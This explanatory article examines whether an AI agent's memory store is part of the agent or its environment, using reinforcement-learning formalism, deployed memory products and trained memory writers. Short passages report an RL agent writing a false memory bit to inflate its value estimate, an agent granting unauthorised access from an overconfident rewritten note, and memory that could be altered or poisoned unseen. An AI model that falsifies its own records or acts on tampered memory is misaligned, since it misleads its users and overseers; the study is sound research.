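# Whether external memory belongs to the AI agent or to its environment

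## AI agents, their memory stores and the question of where the agent ends

An AI agent is a computer system that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and chooses an action in response. Many agents in use in 2026 run on a language model, a neural network that reads and produces text. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while the agent works, so the model by itself retains nothing from one job to the next. Developers therefore give the agent a memory store, which is data outside the model that the agent can write and later read. The store is often just a folder of text files.

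It is unclear whether an agent's memory store belongs to the agent or to its environment. The store sits on a disk or in a database, where people and other programs can often reach it like any other file. But the agent's later behaviour depends on what the store holds, much as a person's behaviour depends on what they remember. Writing to the store changes the agent if the store is part of it, but is an action on the world if the store is part of the environment. The choice matters because several claims about agents, including some about safety, use the words "agent" and "environment" without defining the boundary between them.

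### The reinforcement-learning loop

"Agent" and "environment" have technical meanings in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook (2018), defines the agent as the learner and decision maker, and the environment as everything outside it. At each step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and the next observation. The agent's policy, written π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of choosing action a in situation s. Training adjusts the policy to increase reward.

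Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It distinguishes two battery levels, high and low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its charger. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs out, because someone then has to rescue it. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a complete policy for this task. Although the battery is inside the robot, its charge is part of the situation the agent faces. Sutton and Barto also treat a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment, so the boundary between agent and environment usually lies inside the physical body.

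What the agent tries to maximise is the return, a sum of future rewards in which later ones usually count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward eleven steps ahead counts about 35 per cent as much as the same reward at the next step. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". The word can also apply to longer horizons. An agent that gives weight to every move of the current game but none to the next game is myopic with respect to the game.

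An episode is the stretch of interaction over which training adds up the reward, and a game is a typical example. After each episode, the environment returns to a standard starting state, or to one drawn at random from a standard distribution, so that the next episode "begins independently of how the previous one ended". For example, a chess program that loses its queen in one game starts the next game with a queen.

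### Hidden facts and one bit of memory

In the easiest problems, the agent has full observability, meaning that each observation contains everything about the past that is relevant to the future. Often the agent lacks full observability, and the problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which observations may not reveal the full state of the world.

*The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with a small grid in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a cookie. An invisible force pulls the agent down, so nine out of ten attempts to move up end in a move down. A button switches the force off, or back on. The best plan is to press the button first and then go for the cookie, but each square looks the same whether the force is on or off, so a policy based only on the current observation has to treat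 the two cases alike. A single bit of memory solves this, because the agent can write a 1 after pressing the button and later read the bit to know whether the force is on.

Toro Icarte and colleagues put that bit in a "memory-augmented environment", made up of the original grid and a memory module. The agent's observation includes the contents of the memory, and each action includes a choice of what to write to memory. Like the grid, the memory resets to a starting value at the beginning of every episode.

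Two decades earlier, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling used the same device in *Learning Policies with External Memory* and drew the line between agent and environment less clearly. They compare external memory to making a grocery list, tying a string around a finger, or putting a book by the door so as not to forget it in the morning, all of which change the world. But they also describe the agent as having two components, a set of memory bits and a reinforcement-learning agent. In the same paragraph, they distinguish the "internal agent", to which the memory is external, from the "entire agent", which includes it.

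### The parts of a language-model agent

Each call to a language model takes in text, up to a maximum length, and produces more text. The text that the model can take into account in one call is its context window. The model keeps no record between calls, and *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, calls language models stateless in this sense. A conversation can seem continuous because software sends the earlier turns back in with every new one.

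That software, the harness, assembles the context window and gives the model tools, which are operations such as searching the web, running a program or editing a file. The model can only request these operations, by producing text in an agreed format. The harness carries out the request and puts the result into the next call. When a long session is about to overflow the window, the harness may replace the history with a summary, which is called context compaction.

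The harness also gives access to the memory store. Luo and colleagues describe this as a policy with three inputs: the fixed instructions, the current observation, and whatever the agent has just retrieved from its store. They distinguish the retrieved text from the store as a whole, which is useful because if a store holds thousands of notes and only two reach the context window, only those two can directly affect the next action.

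Another survey, *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), divides the life of a memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. Formation extracts what is worth keeping from a tool result or a line of reasoning. Evolution merges it with older entries, resolves conflicts and discards what is no longer useful. Retrieval brings back what suits the current task. The survey's equations give memory its own state, separate from that of the environment. But its list of the kinds of action an agent can take places "modifying a shared memory buffer" under control of the external environment, next to editing a software repository. Sharing may explain the difference, since a buffer that several agents write to looks more like a common workspace than one agent's memory, but many real stores are shared.

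### One note, from writing to retrieval

Suppose that on Monday a salesperson tells an assistant to remember that a customer, Acme Corp, prefers follow-ups by email. This request is from *Memory tool*, a documentation page by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The page explains how to add memory to an application, in enough detail to trace what happens to the note.

The application sends the salesperson's message to the model together with an entry that turns on the memory tool. Anthropic's servers add an instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else and to assume that the context window might disappear at any moment. The model first asks for a listing of the directory, then asks to create a file there, giving a path and a line of text about Acme. A request from the model to add, change or delete something in the store is called a memory write. Nothing is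 on disk until the application checks that the path lies inside the permitted directory and writes the file to whatever storage its developer has chosen. The application then reports success. When the session ends, the context is lost. A session is one continuous run of a deployed agent, such as a conversation or a task.

On Thursday a colleague opens a new session and asks for help with the next contact with Acme. The new context window contains nothing from Monday, and the weights haven't changed. As instructed, the model requests the directory listing, finds a file with a name that looks relevant and requests its contents. The application returns them, so the sentence about email is now in the context window with the colleague's request. The assistant drafts an email, when it might otherwise have drafted notes for a phone call.

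The application stored the note for the three days in between. Anthropic advises developers to delete files that haven't been read for a long time and to consider removing sensitive data before saving. It also notes that the model reads whatever text the application returns. If someone had changed "email" to "phone" on Wednesday, the model would have had no other record of Monday's conversation to check the note against.

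### Memory in deployed agents

Products differ in who writes the memory. According to *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, carries knowledge between sessions in two kinds of file. The user writes standing instructions, and the model writes notes for itself on matters such as build commands and past bugs. In every session, the harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index to the model's notes, whichever comes first. The model opens the detailed notes as it needs them.

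ChatGPT, OpenAI's assistant, has moved away from notes of this kind. When its memory feature launched in April 2024, the model wrote memories only during a conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in June 2026, describes a background process that has since taken over much of the work. It goes through many past chats and revises the memories the assistant will use in later ones. After a trip, for example, it can change a memory that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went, and it does this outside any conversation with the user. OpenAI's programming agent Codex also generates its memories in the background, once a thread has been idle for long enough. OpenAI's *Memories* lists settings that assign separate models to extracting and consolidating these memories, so the model that writes a Codex memory may not be the one that later acts on it.

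People can change these stores as well. Claude Code's notes are plain text that the user can edit or delete. Codex's files are also on the user's machine, but OpenAI advises against relying mainly on hand edits to control them. The most elaborate arrangement is in Claude Managed Agents, a service on which developers run their own agents. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains that a store there appears to the agent as an ordinary directory, that several sessions can share it, and that the developer decides for each session whether the agent can write to it or only read it. Developers can also correct entries directly or fill a store before any agent runs, and a version history shows who changed what. In the service's log, the agent's memory reads and writes appear as ordinary tool calls.

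Most of these systems keep a memory until someone deliberately clears it, and clearing it is easy to get wrong. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so the user has to remove both. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says the Claude app works the same way. The Claude app also has a button that permanently deletes all memories, and an organisation's owner who switches memory off deletes every member's memories at once. Both apps have a mode in which conversations create no memories.

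Ending a session clears the context window but leaves the memory store unchanged. It is therefore not a reset in the reinforcement learning sense. A reset returns the environment and any memory to a state independent of earlier events.

### Two descriptions of the same write

On the inside framing, the agent is the model together with its store, so Monday's write changed the agent by giving it a new tendency to email Acme. On the outside framing, the agent is the model with its fixed policy, and the store is part of the environment. Monday's write was then an action on the environment, and the same agent read the result on Thursday. The file and the resulting email are identical on both framings, which are formally equivalent with suitable definitions.

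Sutton and Barto use driving as an exercise in where to draw the line between agent and environment. A driver's actions could be defined as muscle twitches, movements of the steering wheel, the torque of the tyres on the road, or choices of where to go. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these, or whether the choice is free. Their working rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is outside it, but they add that the line can be drawn in different places for different purposes.

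Whether a memory store is part of the agent affects several other questions. One is whether an agent that writes to its memory is modifying itself, that is, changing the part of itself that determines its later behaviour. Another is whether Monday and Thursday are two episodes or, because the note connects them, one longer episode. This matters for myopia, because an assistant that looks no further than the end of its session would seem to have no reason to leave a note for a later one. The answer also affects what falls within the agent's sphere of influence, the set of variables outside the agent that its actions can affect. The Acme file can be in that set only if it is outside the agent.

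## Two equivalent descriptions of an agent with a memory

The inside and outside framings give the same probability to every possible course of events. The proof consists of defining each kind of agent and writing this probability as a product whose factors can be grouped in two ways. Regrouping them leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged but changes some of the quantities researchers compute about the agent, including the best score it could have achieved.

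### The memory as part of the environment

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a POMDP as a set of states, a set of observations, a set of actions and a set of rewards, with a discount factor and three probability rules:

- μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in state s.
- p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ and reward r.
- ω(o | s) is the probability of observation o in state s.

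The agent receives o but never s itself. An external memory module adds four more items:

- M is the set of memory states, meaning everything the memory could contain.
- W is the set of write actions.
- Γ(m′ | m, w, o, a, r, o′) is the update rule. It gives the probability that the contents go from m to m′ after write w, and it may also depend on the current observation, the action, the reward and the next observation.
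- η(m) is the probability that the memory starts an episode with contents m.

For a single bit, M and W are both {0, 1}, and the update rule copies the written value into the bit. The update rule is more complex in another of Toro Icarte and colleagues' modules, where the agent only chooses whether to save the current observation, and the module adds it to a short list and drops the oldest entry. Unlike an agent that can set a bit freely, an agent with this module can't record an event that never happened. In the Acme example, the update rule would include the application checking the file path and writing the file to disk.

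Combining the POMDP with the module gives a larger POMDP. Its state is the triple (s, m, o), its observation is the pair (o, m), and its action is the pair (a, w). The probability of moving from one state to the next is

p(s′, r | s, a) · ω(o′ | s′) · Γ(m′ | m, w, o, a, r, o′)

The state includes the current observation because the module may need to save it. The agent itself remembers nothing, so its policy, π(a, w | o, m), depends only on the current observation, which includes m. This formalizes the outside framing. The best memoryless policy for the larger problem is at least as good as the best one for the original, since the agent can always ignore the memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues also prove that, if the memory is expressive enough, the best memoryless policy does as well as the best policy that uses the whole history.

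### The memory as part of the agent

The inside framing also has a standard formal version, the finite-state controller. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) defines it as a finite set of memory nodes, a starting node and two rules. In the notation used here, α(a | m, o) is the probability of action a when the controller is in node m and observes o, and δ(m′ | m, o, a) is the probability that it then moves to node m′. The environment is the original POMDP, with no memory in it.

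A recurrent policy works the same way, but its internal state is a list of numbers. At each step, a neural network computes a new list from the previous one and the latest observation. *Recurrent Reinforcement Learning with Memoroids* (Morad, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes recurrent networks and transformers (the architecture of most language models) as converting the trajectory so far into a hidden state with the Markov property, meaning that it contains whatever in the past matters for the future.

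Junges and colleagues work through one step of a controller with two nodes. In node 1, the controller picks a certain action with probability 0.5. That action takes the environment to a certain state with probability 0.6. The controller then stays in node 1 with probability 0.5. All three happen with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. The 0.6 comes from the environment and each 0.5 from the controller, but this division can't be recovered from the 0.15 alone.

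### One product, two groupings

The same holds for a whole trajectory. For an agent with an external memory module, the probability of a particular sequence of states, observations, memory contents, actions, writes and rewards is

μ(s₀) · ω(o₀ | s₀) · η(m₀) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ, wₜ | oₜ, mₜ) · p(sₜ₊₁, rₜ | sₜ, aₜ) · ω(oₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁) · Γ(mₜ₊₁ | mₜ, wₜ, oₜ, aₜ, rₜ, oₜ₊₁)

where ∏ₜ means that the four factors after it recur, multiplied together, for every step t. Leaving out what each factor depends on, the two framings group them as follows:

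- Outside framing: [π] × [p · ω · Γ]
- Inside framing: [π · Γ] × [p · ω]

In the outside grouping, the first bracket is a memoryless policy and the second is the augmented environment. In the inside grouping, the first bracket is a controller whose internal state is m, and the second is the original environment. The write w has become a step inside the agent. Summing over the possible writes removes it:

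Σ_w π(a, w | o, m) · Γ(m′ | m, w, o, a, r, o′)

This is the probability that the controller takes action a and ends up with memory m′, given the reward and the next observation. If a write simply sets the memory's contents, the sum reduces to α(a | m, o) · δ(m′ | m, o, a), which is Junges and colleagues' controller. The starting distribution η moves into the agent along with Γ.

The probability of a trajectory is a product of factors, and the two framings only group those factors differently, so every trajectory has the same probability under both. The usual way to compare two hypotheses is to divide the probability of the data under one by its probability under the other. Even for a complete record of an agent's history, including every message, file and reward, this ratio is exactly 1, however long the record is. Behavioural data therefore can't favour either framing.

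A controller can also be converted into an external memory. For a controller with k nodes, Junges and colleagues make k copies of the POMDP, one for each node. The agent observes which copy it is in, and each action also specifies the next copy. They call this a k-unfolding and prove that memoryless policies on the unfolded problem generate exactly the same set of Markov chains as k-node controllers on the original. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) uses unfolding in software for designing controllers. It first unfolds the POMDP, which multiplies the numbers of states and observations by the number of memory nodes, and then searches only memoryless policies.

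Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, treat the external-memory policies of Peshkin and colleagues as a special case of finite controllers. They also describe a controller's internal memory as if it were outside the agent, by embedding the agent in the product of the environment and the controller's nodes, where it sees the current node but not the environment's state.

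### Conditions for an exact match

The regrouping works for any particular agent with an external memory module, but the two descriptions cover the same class of agents only if they allow the same kinds of rule. Suppose a controller chooses between two actions by a coin flip, then moves to node 2 after the first action and to node 1 after the second. A memoryless policy on the unfolded problem can do the same, because it chooses each action together with a write. But some definitions of a controller don't let the update rule depend on the action. Junges and colleagues point out that such a controller has to use the same update probabilities after both actions, so it can't record which one it took. Under that definition, the outside description covers agents that the inside description excludes.

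Timing can cause a mismatch too. Some controllers update their memory after seeing the next observation, but a write chosen together with the action is chosen before that observation arrives. Junges and colleagues insert an extra state after every action so that the memory can be updated there. Meuleau and colleagues have the agent choose, along with its action, a rule that assigns a next node to each observation it might receive.

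Writing to memory may also take time. Peshkin and colleagues consider two ways to give an agent L bits of memory. The first adds actions that each change one bit, so each write uses a step the agent could have spent doing something else. The second pairs every ordinary action with every possible setting of the memory, which multiplies the number of actions by 2ᴸ but lets the agent write while it acts. Only the second matches a controller step for step. They usually choose the first because the action set is smaller, and they suggest not discounting the steps spent on memory. A language-model agent that must make a separate tool request to save a note is closer to the first design.

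Lastly, Γ depends only on what the agent observes or does. If someone changes "email" to "phone" in the Acme file on Wednesday, the update depends on a person, who is part of the environment's hidden state s. The outside framing handles this easily, as one part of the environment altering another. The inside framing can describe it only by adding an input that reaches the agent's internal state without passing through its observations. This is one reason to consider control over the store as a test of where it belongs, although either answer is consistent with the algebra.

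### A cart with one bit

Peshkin and colleagues' load-unload problem is small enough to describe fully under both framings. A cart must drive from an unloading point to a loading point and back, and it earns a reward when it returns with a load. It can't observe whether it is loaded. The smallest version has three locations in a row, and the middle one looks the same in both directions, so a memoryless cart can't tell which way to go from there.

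One bit is enough. The cart sets it to 1 at the unloading point and to 0 at the loading point, and in the middle it drives right if the bit is 1 and left if it is 0. If the cart can write while it moves, a successful trip takes four steps:

| Step | Location | Bit observed | Bit written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unloading point | 0 | 1 | Right |
| 2 | Middle | 1 | 1 | Right |
| 3 | Loading point | 1 | 0 | Left |
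| 4 | Middle | 0 | 0 | Left |

On the outside framing, the bit is like a switch beside the track. The cart has a fixed response to each combination of location and switch position, and it turns left at step 4 because its input is different from its input at step 2. On the inside framing, the cart has two internal states, say "fetching" and "returning". Its input is the same at steps 2 and 4, but it responds differently because its internal state has changed.

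Every probability in this example is 1. Suppose instead that each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the cart where it is, and that each attempt to change the bit succeeds with probability 0.99. At step 3 the cart has to clear the bit and move left, and the probability that both succeed is 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. On the outside framing, the policy contributes a factor of 1 and the environment 0.891, while on the inside framing, the agent contributes 0.99 and the environment 0.9.

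The trip takes four moves and two changes to the bit, so the probability that all of them go right is 0.9⁴ × 0.99², or about 0.643. The outside framing assigns this whole probability to the environment, while the inside framing factors it into 0.980 for the agent and 0.656 for the environment.

Suppose the bit fails to clear at step 3 but the cart moves anyway. It reaches the middle, reads a 1 and drives back to the loading point. On the outside framing, the agent followed its policy and the switch was faulty, whereas on the inside framing, the agent forgot that it had already picked up the load.

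### What depends on the boundary

In reinforcement learning, the optimal action-value function, Q*(s, a), is the expected return (cumulative future reward) from taking action a in situation s and acting optimally from then on. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, argues that Q* is not well defined until someone chooses a boundary between agent and environment. One of his examples is a program that plays Atari games from shrunken images of the screen. The shrinking could be the environment's last step or the agent's first, and Q* is generally different in the two cases. Many learning algorithms, however, do exactly the same computation in both, because the part that learns receives the same numbers. Retrieval from a memory store also sits between the outside world and the trained policy, so the same argument applies to it.

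The theory can then give different answers about the same learner. Jiang's smallest example has two equally likely situations, A and B, and one available action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can't tell A from B and can only predict a reward of 0.5 in both. If whatever merges A and B belongs to the agent, the environment has two situations and the prediction is wrong by 0.5 in each. If it belongs to the environment, the environment has a single situation with a random reward, and a prediction of 0.5 is exactly right.

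A standard guarantee for this kind of learner is

return ≥ optimal return − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx))

C reflects how well the training data cover the available actions, and equals 1 here. The term ε is the error from limited data, which is 0 in this example. The last term, ε_approx, is the average squared difference between Q* and the closest function the learner can represent. With two situations, ε_approx is 0.5² = 0.25, so the guarantee is 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. With one situation, ε_approx is 0 and the guarantee is 0.5. Rewards are never negative here, so any learner would meet a guarantee of −0.5. The learner earns 0.5 on average in either case, since it has only one action.

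Jiang also develops a guarantee that doesn't depend on the boundary. It refers to situations only through the learner's own predictions, averaged over data that running the system naturally produces, and it gives 0.5 under both descriptions of the example. Jiang does not recommend abandoning the older kind of analysis, which makes stronger assumptions but is mathematically easier.

A fixed policy has the same expected return from the start of an episode wherever the boundary lies, because anyone can estimate that return by running the agent many times and averaging the results. The optimal policy and the optimal return do depend on the boundary. If the cart's unreliable bit is part of the environment, no memoryless policy can make the bit reliable, so the optimal return already allows for its failures. If the bit is part of the agent, the failures are the agent's, and a natural standard of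 comparison is a controller that never forgets. The same cart could therefore be close to optimal by the first standard and fall short by the second.

Jiang makes a similar point about resetting a simulator to an earlier state. An experimenter can restore the computer's entire memory or replay the same actions and observations from the start. If the restored memory includes the random-number generator, a game that seemed random becomes completely predictable. An experimenter resetting an agent's environment must similarly choose whether to restore the memory store. On the outside framing, restoring it is part of resetting the environment, but on the inside framing it also resets part of the agent.

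### Where recent work draws the line

Anyone who trains a language-model agent by reinforcement learning has to choose a boundary between the agent and its environment, because the algorithm requires a definition of an action. MiniMax (2026), the developer of the M2 series of language models, draws it "at the model's generation interface". Under this definition, the model is the policy, and the environment is everything outside the model's text generation, including context management, memory access, web searches and running code. One action is one complete output from the model, which may contain reasoning, a tool request, an instruction to manage the context or a message to another agent.

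One advantage is that training doesn't depend on where the model's context came from. The harness may have added a message, cut old material or rewritten the entire history, and in each case training treats the resulting context and the model's output as one example. The training system only has to record what goes into the model and what comes out, so it can work with agents whose internal code it can't inspect. MiniMax reports using this approach with hundreds of harnesses.

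MiniMax describes the setup as a fully observable Markov decision process in which the state includes the current contents of the context window. This is a simplification for an agent with a memory store, because two sessions with identical contexts could make the same request to open a file and receive different text if the files differ. In the augmented POMDP, the context window is an observation, and the full state also includes the store.

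MiniMax's own terminology shows how easily the boundary between agent and environment can be redrawn. MiniMax treats managing the context and accessing memory as part of the environment in its equations, but uses the name "Agent Side" for the module that does both when it describes the software.

Surveys of agent design tend to treat memory as part of the agent. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from a POMDP and adds a set of memory states, an update rule and a starting distribution. These correspond to M, Γ and η in Toro Icarte and colleagues' module, but the survey calls them "explicit agent memory" and keeps them separate from the environment's state. Hu and colleagues also separate memory from the environment's state in their equations.

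The choices suit different purposes. MiniMax wants to train one set of weights that will work in many harnesses, so it helps to treat the harness as part of the model's environment. Yang and colleagues are interested in the cost of running an entire agent. Their formula adds the costs of tool use, memory access and repeated attempts to the cost of generating text, so leaving the memory out of the agent would omit part of the total.

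### Holding what the agent has just read

Even if the memory is treated as part of the environment, an agent needs some internal state. Toro Icarte and colleagues' agent sees the entire memory at every step, which is practical for one bit but not for thousands of files. An agent with a large store has to request what it reads, and the text arrives later. To use that text, it needs either a single operation that reads a file and acts on the contents, or somewhere to keep the text until it acts. When the assistant drafted Thursday's email to Acme, its context window held the directory listing it needed to choose a file, the file it needed to choose between email and phone, and the colleague's request, which it needed throughout.

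MiniMax's boundary puts even the context window in the environment. The model then has no memory between calls, but it still has to retain information during a call. It generates its output a small piece at a time, and each piece depends on intermediate results that the model has computed from the text so far. Without those results, the note about email could not affect the draft.

The blog post *How to Disentangle the Past and the Future* compares a memoryless agent to a keyboard. A great deal of information passes through a keyboard over the years, but almost all trace of it is gone within seconds, so nobody can tell by examining one whether its owner has copied a presentation to a laptop. For a memoryless agent, the past is connected to the future only through the world outside the agent. Much the same is true of a language model between calls.

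## Learning by trial and error what to write

An agent that can use its past only through a memory store has to learn what to write there. If the store is treated as part of the environment, writes are ordinary actions, so the agent can learn what to record from the same reward it uses to learn how to act. But a write brings no immediate reward. It helps only if the agent later reads it and acts on it, and some standard learning methods estimate such delayed effects poorly.

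### A wrong move that looks right

Toro Icarte and colleagues show this with a tiny problem, the recall task. The agent can take three actions, and every situation looks the same to it. The episode ends after three steps. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it took actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and 0 otherwise. Its memory can hold one past action, and at each step it chooses whether to save the action it is taking.

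Remembering only the last action is enough for perfect play. The agent takes action 1 when the memory is empty, action 2 when it holds a 1 and action 3 when it holds a 2, saving each action as it goes. The reward arrives two steps after the first action, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the correct first action has a value of 0.9² = 0.81.

Suppose the agent already plays perfectly and then, while exploring, starts with action 2 and saves it. It can no longer earn anything in that episode, so the true value of this move is 0. But Q-learning, a standard method, estimates the value of a move from a single step rather than the whole episode. It adds the immediate reward to the discounted estimate for the best move in the next situation. Here the next situation is a memory that holds a 2, and under the perfect policy, action 3 has always earned 1 in that situation. The estimate for the wrong move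 is therefore 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is higher than the 0.81 for the right one.

So the agent switches to the wrong move and stops earning rewards. When Toro Icarte and colleagues ran Q-learning on this task, it kept jumping back and forth between the perfect policy and one that earned nothing.

This happens because the augmented problem is not Markov in what the agent sees. When the memory holds a 2, the agent may have taken actions 1 and 2, in which case action 3 earns 1, or action 2 alone, in which case action 3 earns nothing. The full state of the augmented POMDP differs between the two cases, but the agent sees only the memory and an observation that never changes. Q-learning therefore treats them as the same and gives the second the value of the first. Toro Icarte and colleagues call a step like this a "non-Markovian shortcut".

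Longer returns help because they replace estimates with rewards the agent received. Adding up all three steps after a start with action 2 gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0 = 0, and the shortcut disappears. Longer returns are also noisier, because they depend on more chance events. A larger memory helps by letting the agent tell the right path from the wrong one. With room for two actions, the memory holds a 1 and a 2 on the right path but only a 2 on the wrong one.

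### Recording something that hasn't happened

A related problem arises in the grid with the cookie and the invisible force, which Toro Icarte and colleagues call the gravity domain. Suppose that from a certain square the agent is 10 steps from the cookie if the force is off, and 16 steps if it has to press the button first. With a discount factor of 0.95, the square is worth about 0.63 in the first case and 0.46 in the second. An agent that has learned to use its bit properly therefore values the square at 0.63 when the bit is 1 and 0.46 when it is 0. It can then raise its estimate from 0.46 to 0.63 by writing a 1 without pressing the button, even though the force is still on. On the outside framing, the agent has tampered with a signal it depends on, while on the inside framing it has acquired a false belief.

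False records also spoil the true ones. The value of action a given observation o, which here includes the memory, is an average over the states the agent might be in:

q_π(o, a) = Σₛ P_π(s | o) · q_π(s, a)

The probability of being in state s when the agent sees o, P_π(s | o), depends on the policy π. If the agent often writes a 1 too early, a 1 can mean either "force off" or "force on", and its value falls. Pressing the button and recording it then looks less worthwhile than it is. Every large change in how the agent writes changes what its records mean, which is one reason methods that change the policy in small steps do better here.

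Toro Icarte and colleagues compare memories that give the agent different amounts of control over what is stored. A Bk memory has k bits, which the agent can set to any values. An Ok memory is a list of up to k observations that the agent chose to save. An OAk memory saves the action along with the observation. The recall task above used OA1. A Kk memory saves every observation automatically, so it always holds the latest k.

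With an Ok memory, the agent can save the observation from the button's square only while standing on it. This makes false records less common but still possible, because a second press turns the force back on while the old observation may remain in memory. Such memories also allow fewer shortcuts than free bits do. In the recall task, only action 2 can put a 2 into an OA1 memory, whereas an agent with two free bits can pair any of the three first moves with the code that normally means "actions 1 and 2 are done". Free bits also give the agent more actions to explore. Six of them make the set of actions 64 times larger, whereas O6 only doubles it.

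Another weakness of free bits is that they carry no information until the agent writes them consistently. Toro Icarte and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-step task that has four actions, numbered 0 to 3. Action 0 followed by 2 earns 1, the highest reward, and 1 followed by 3 earns 0.75. An agent that starts by acting and writing at random can't tell from its bits which action it took first. Averaged over all first actions, 3 is the best second action, at 0.5625, while 2 averages −2.375 because it earns −5 after two of the four. So the agent learns to finish with 3, which makes 1 its best first action. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, an idealised learner with perfect value estimates gets stuck at 0.75 however many bits it has. A learner with OA1 reached the best policy in their test, because a saved action records what the agent did from the first episode onward.

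Language-model agents can write almost anything to their stores, and these have similar problems. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose calls to an online service time out a few times. The agent notes that the service has failed, avoids it from then on, and so never collects the evidence that would correct the note. Unlike a bit set too early, the note is based on real observations, but the agent is again judging its options by a record that goes beyond the facts. Liao and colleagues instead store several possible explanations, each with a confidence score. When they planted false conclusions in memory, this design corrected them at nearly twice the rate of a memory that keeps a single conclusion.

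Rewriting can also make a record more certain than its source. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), the step that extracts facts from a conversation turned a casual, hedged remark into a confident, dated statement, and the agent granted unauthorised access because of it. Keeping the original words is closer to an Ok memory. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) reports that verbatim chunks work better than extracted notes in long conversations. In one of its examples, a user asks for type hints everywhere in a program, and the summary drops "everywhere".

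### Experiments with small agents

In 1999, Peshkin and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on five small problems. SARSA(1) updates after each trial, moving its estimate for every choice the agent made towards the reward that followed. VAPS(1) adjusts the policy directly, and gives most of the credit or blame to actions that the agent took more often than its policy would predict. One problem needed no memory. The other four were a maze with 11 states but only 6 distinct observations, and three versions of the cart that carries loads. In these four, the agent had one bit of memory, and each write took a separate step.

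Both algorithms easily learned the first problem, the maze and the smallest cart task. They did about equally well on a cart task with five locations, averaged over 50 runs of 1,000 trials each. Most runs found the shortest solution and kept to it, though a few later lost it. The last version added a second loading point, where the cart picked up a load that earned a penalty. On this version, VAPS(1) consistently came close to the best policy, but SARSA(1) did not. Even an agent with a good policy sometimes reaches the wrong loading point while exploring, and SARSA(1) then counts the penalty equally against every choice in the trial, including correct writes. SARSA worked best on the two harder tasks when it used the return from the whole trial, as the recall task would suggest.

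Toro Icarte and colleagues ran larger experiments, with neural networks and 30 runs for each kind of memory. They trained with PPO, an algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, and compared external memories with an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. In two tasks where a featureless hallway connects three rooms, agents with O6 and OA6 learned to collect the rewards, while the LSTM did no better than random. In two grid tasks with a narrow field of view, O3 and OA3 found good policies on every run, but about half of the LSTM runs produced poor ones. They also tested two Atari games that need little memory, Pong and Seaquest. O3 was about as good as K3 in Pong and better than the LSTM in Seaquest, while OA3 did badly in both.

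Training was usually faster too, because the learner didn't have to trace errors back through the history. With an Ok memory, training ran between 1.06 and 9.85 times as fast as with the LSTM on ordinary processors, and between 1.71 and 2.94 times as fast on graphics processors. OA3 was an exception in the Atari games, where training on ordinary processors ran at 57 per cent of the LSTM's speed in Pong and 21 per cent in Seaquest.

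### Language models that learn what to store

The same approach now works with text. In *AtomMem*, Huo, Lu and colleagues (2026) train Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to manage a database of notes that starts empty for every task. The model reads a long text in chunks, and at each step it can create, read, update or delete entries. It also has a scratchpad, a single note always in view. The paper says that memory "should be regarded as part of the environment".

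The only reward comes at the end, for a correct answer. The model attempts each task several times, and the advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward for those attempts. If one attempt in four succeeds, its advantage is 0.75 and that of each failure is −0.25. Training applies this number to every token, or piece of text, that the model produced in the attempt. It therefore reinforces a useless note in the successful attempt as much as the note that supplied the answer.

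Even so, the model improved, averaging 58.8 over six sets of document questions and two web-search benchmarks, against 50.3 for the same system without reinforcement learning. MemAgent, a trained system that rewrites one running summary at every step, scored 56.7. Training also led the model to read from its memory less on the document questions, and to create, update and delete entries more. Removing the update operation lowered scores by 4.9 to 7.2 points, while removing deletion lowered them by at most 1.3. When Huo and colleagues capped the database at 20 entries and trained again, the model created fewer entries and made more updates and deletions.

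They acknowledge that sharing one score among all actions is imprecise. Fei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Hy-Memory-30B-A3B*, object that this rewards irrelevant writes and penalises correct ones made alongside a single mistake. The same fault held back SARSA(1) on the cart task. Their method divides a conversation into chunks and scores the writes for each chunk by whether a separate, fixed model can use the store to answer questions about that chunk. Their trained writer averaged 55.49 across four memory systems, against 47.66 for the base model, but they didn't test how much of the gain came from the finer scoring.

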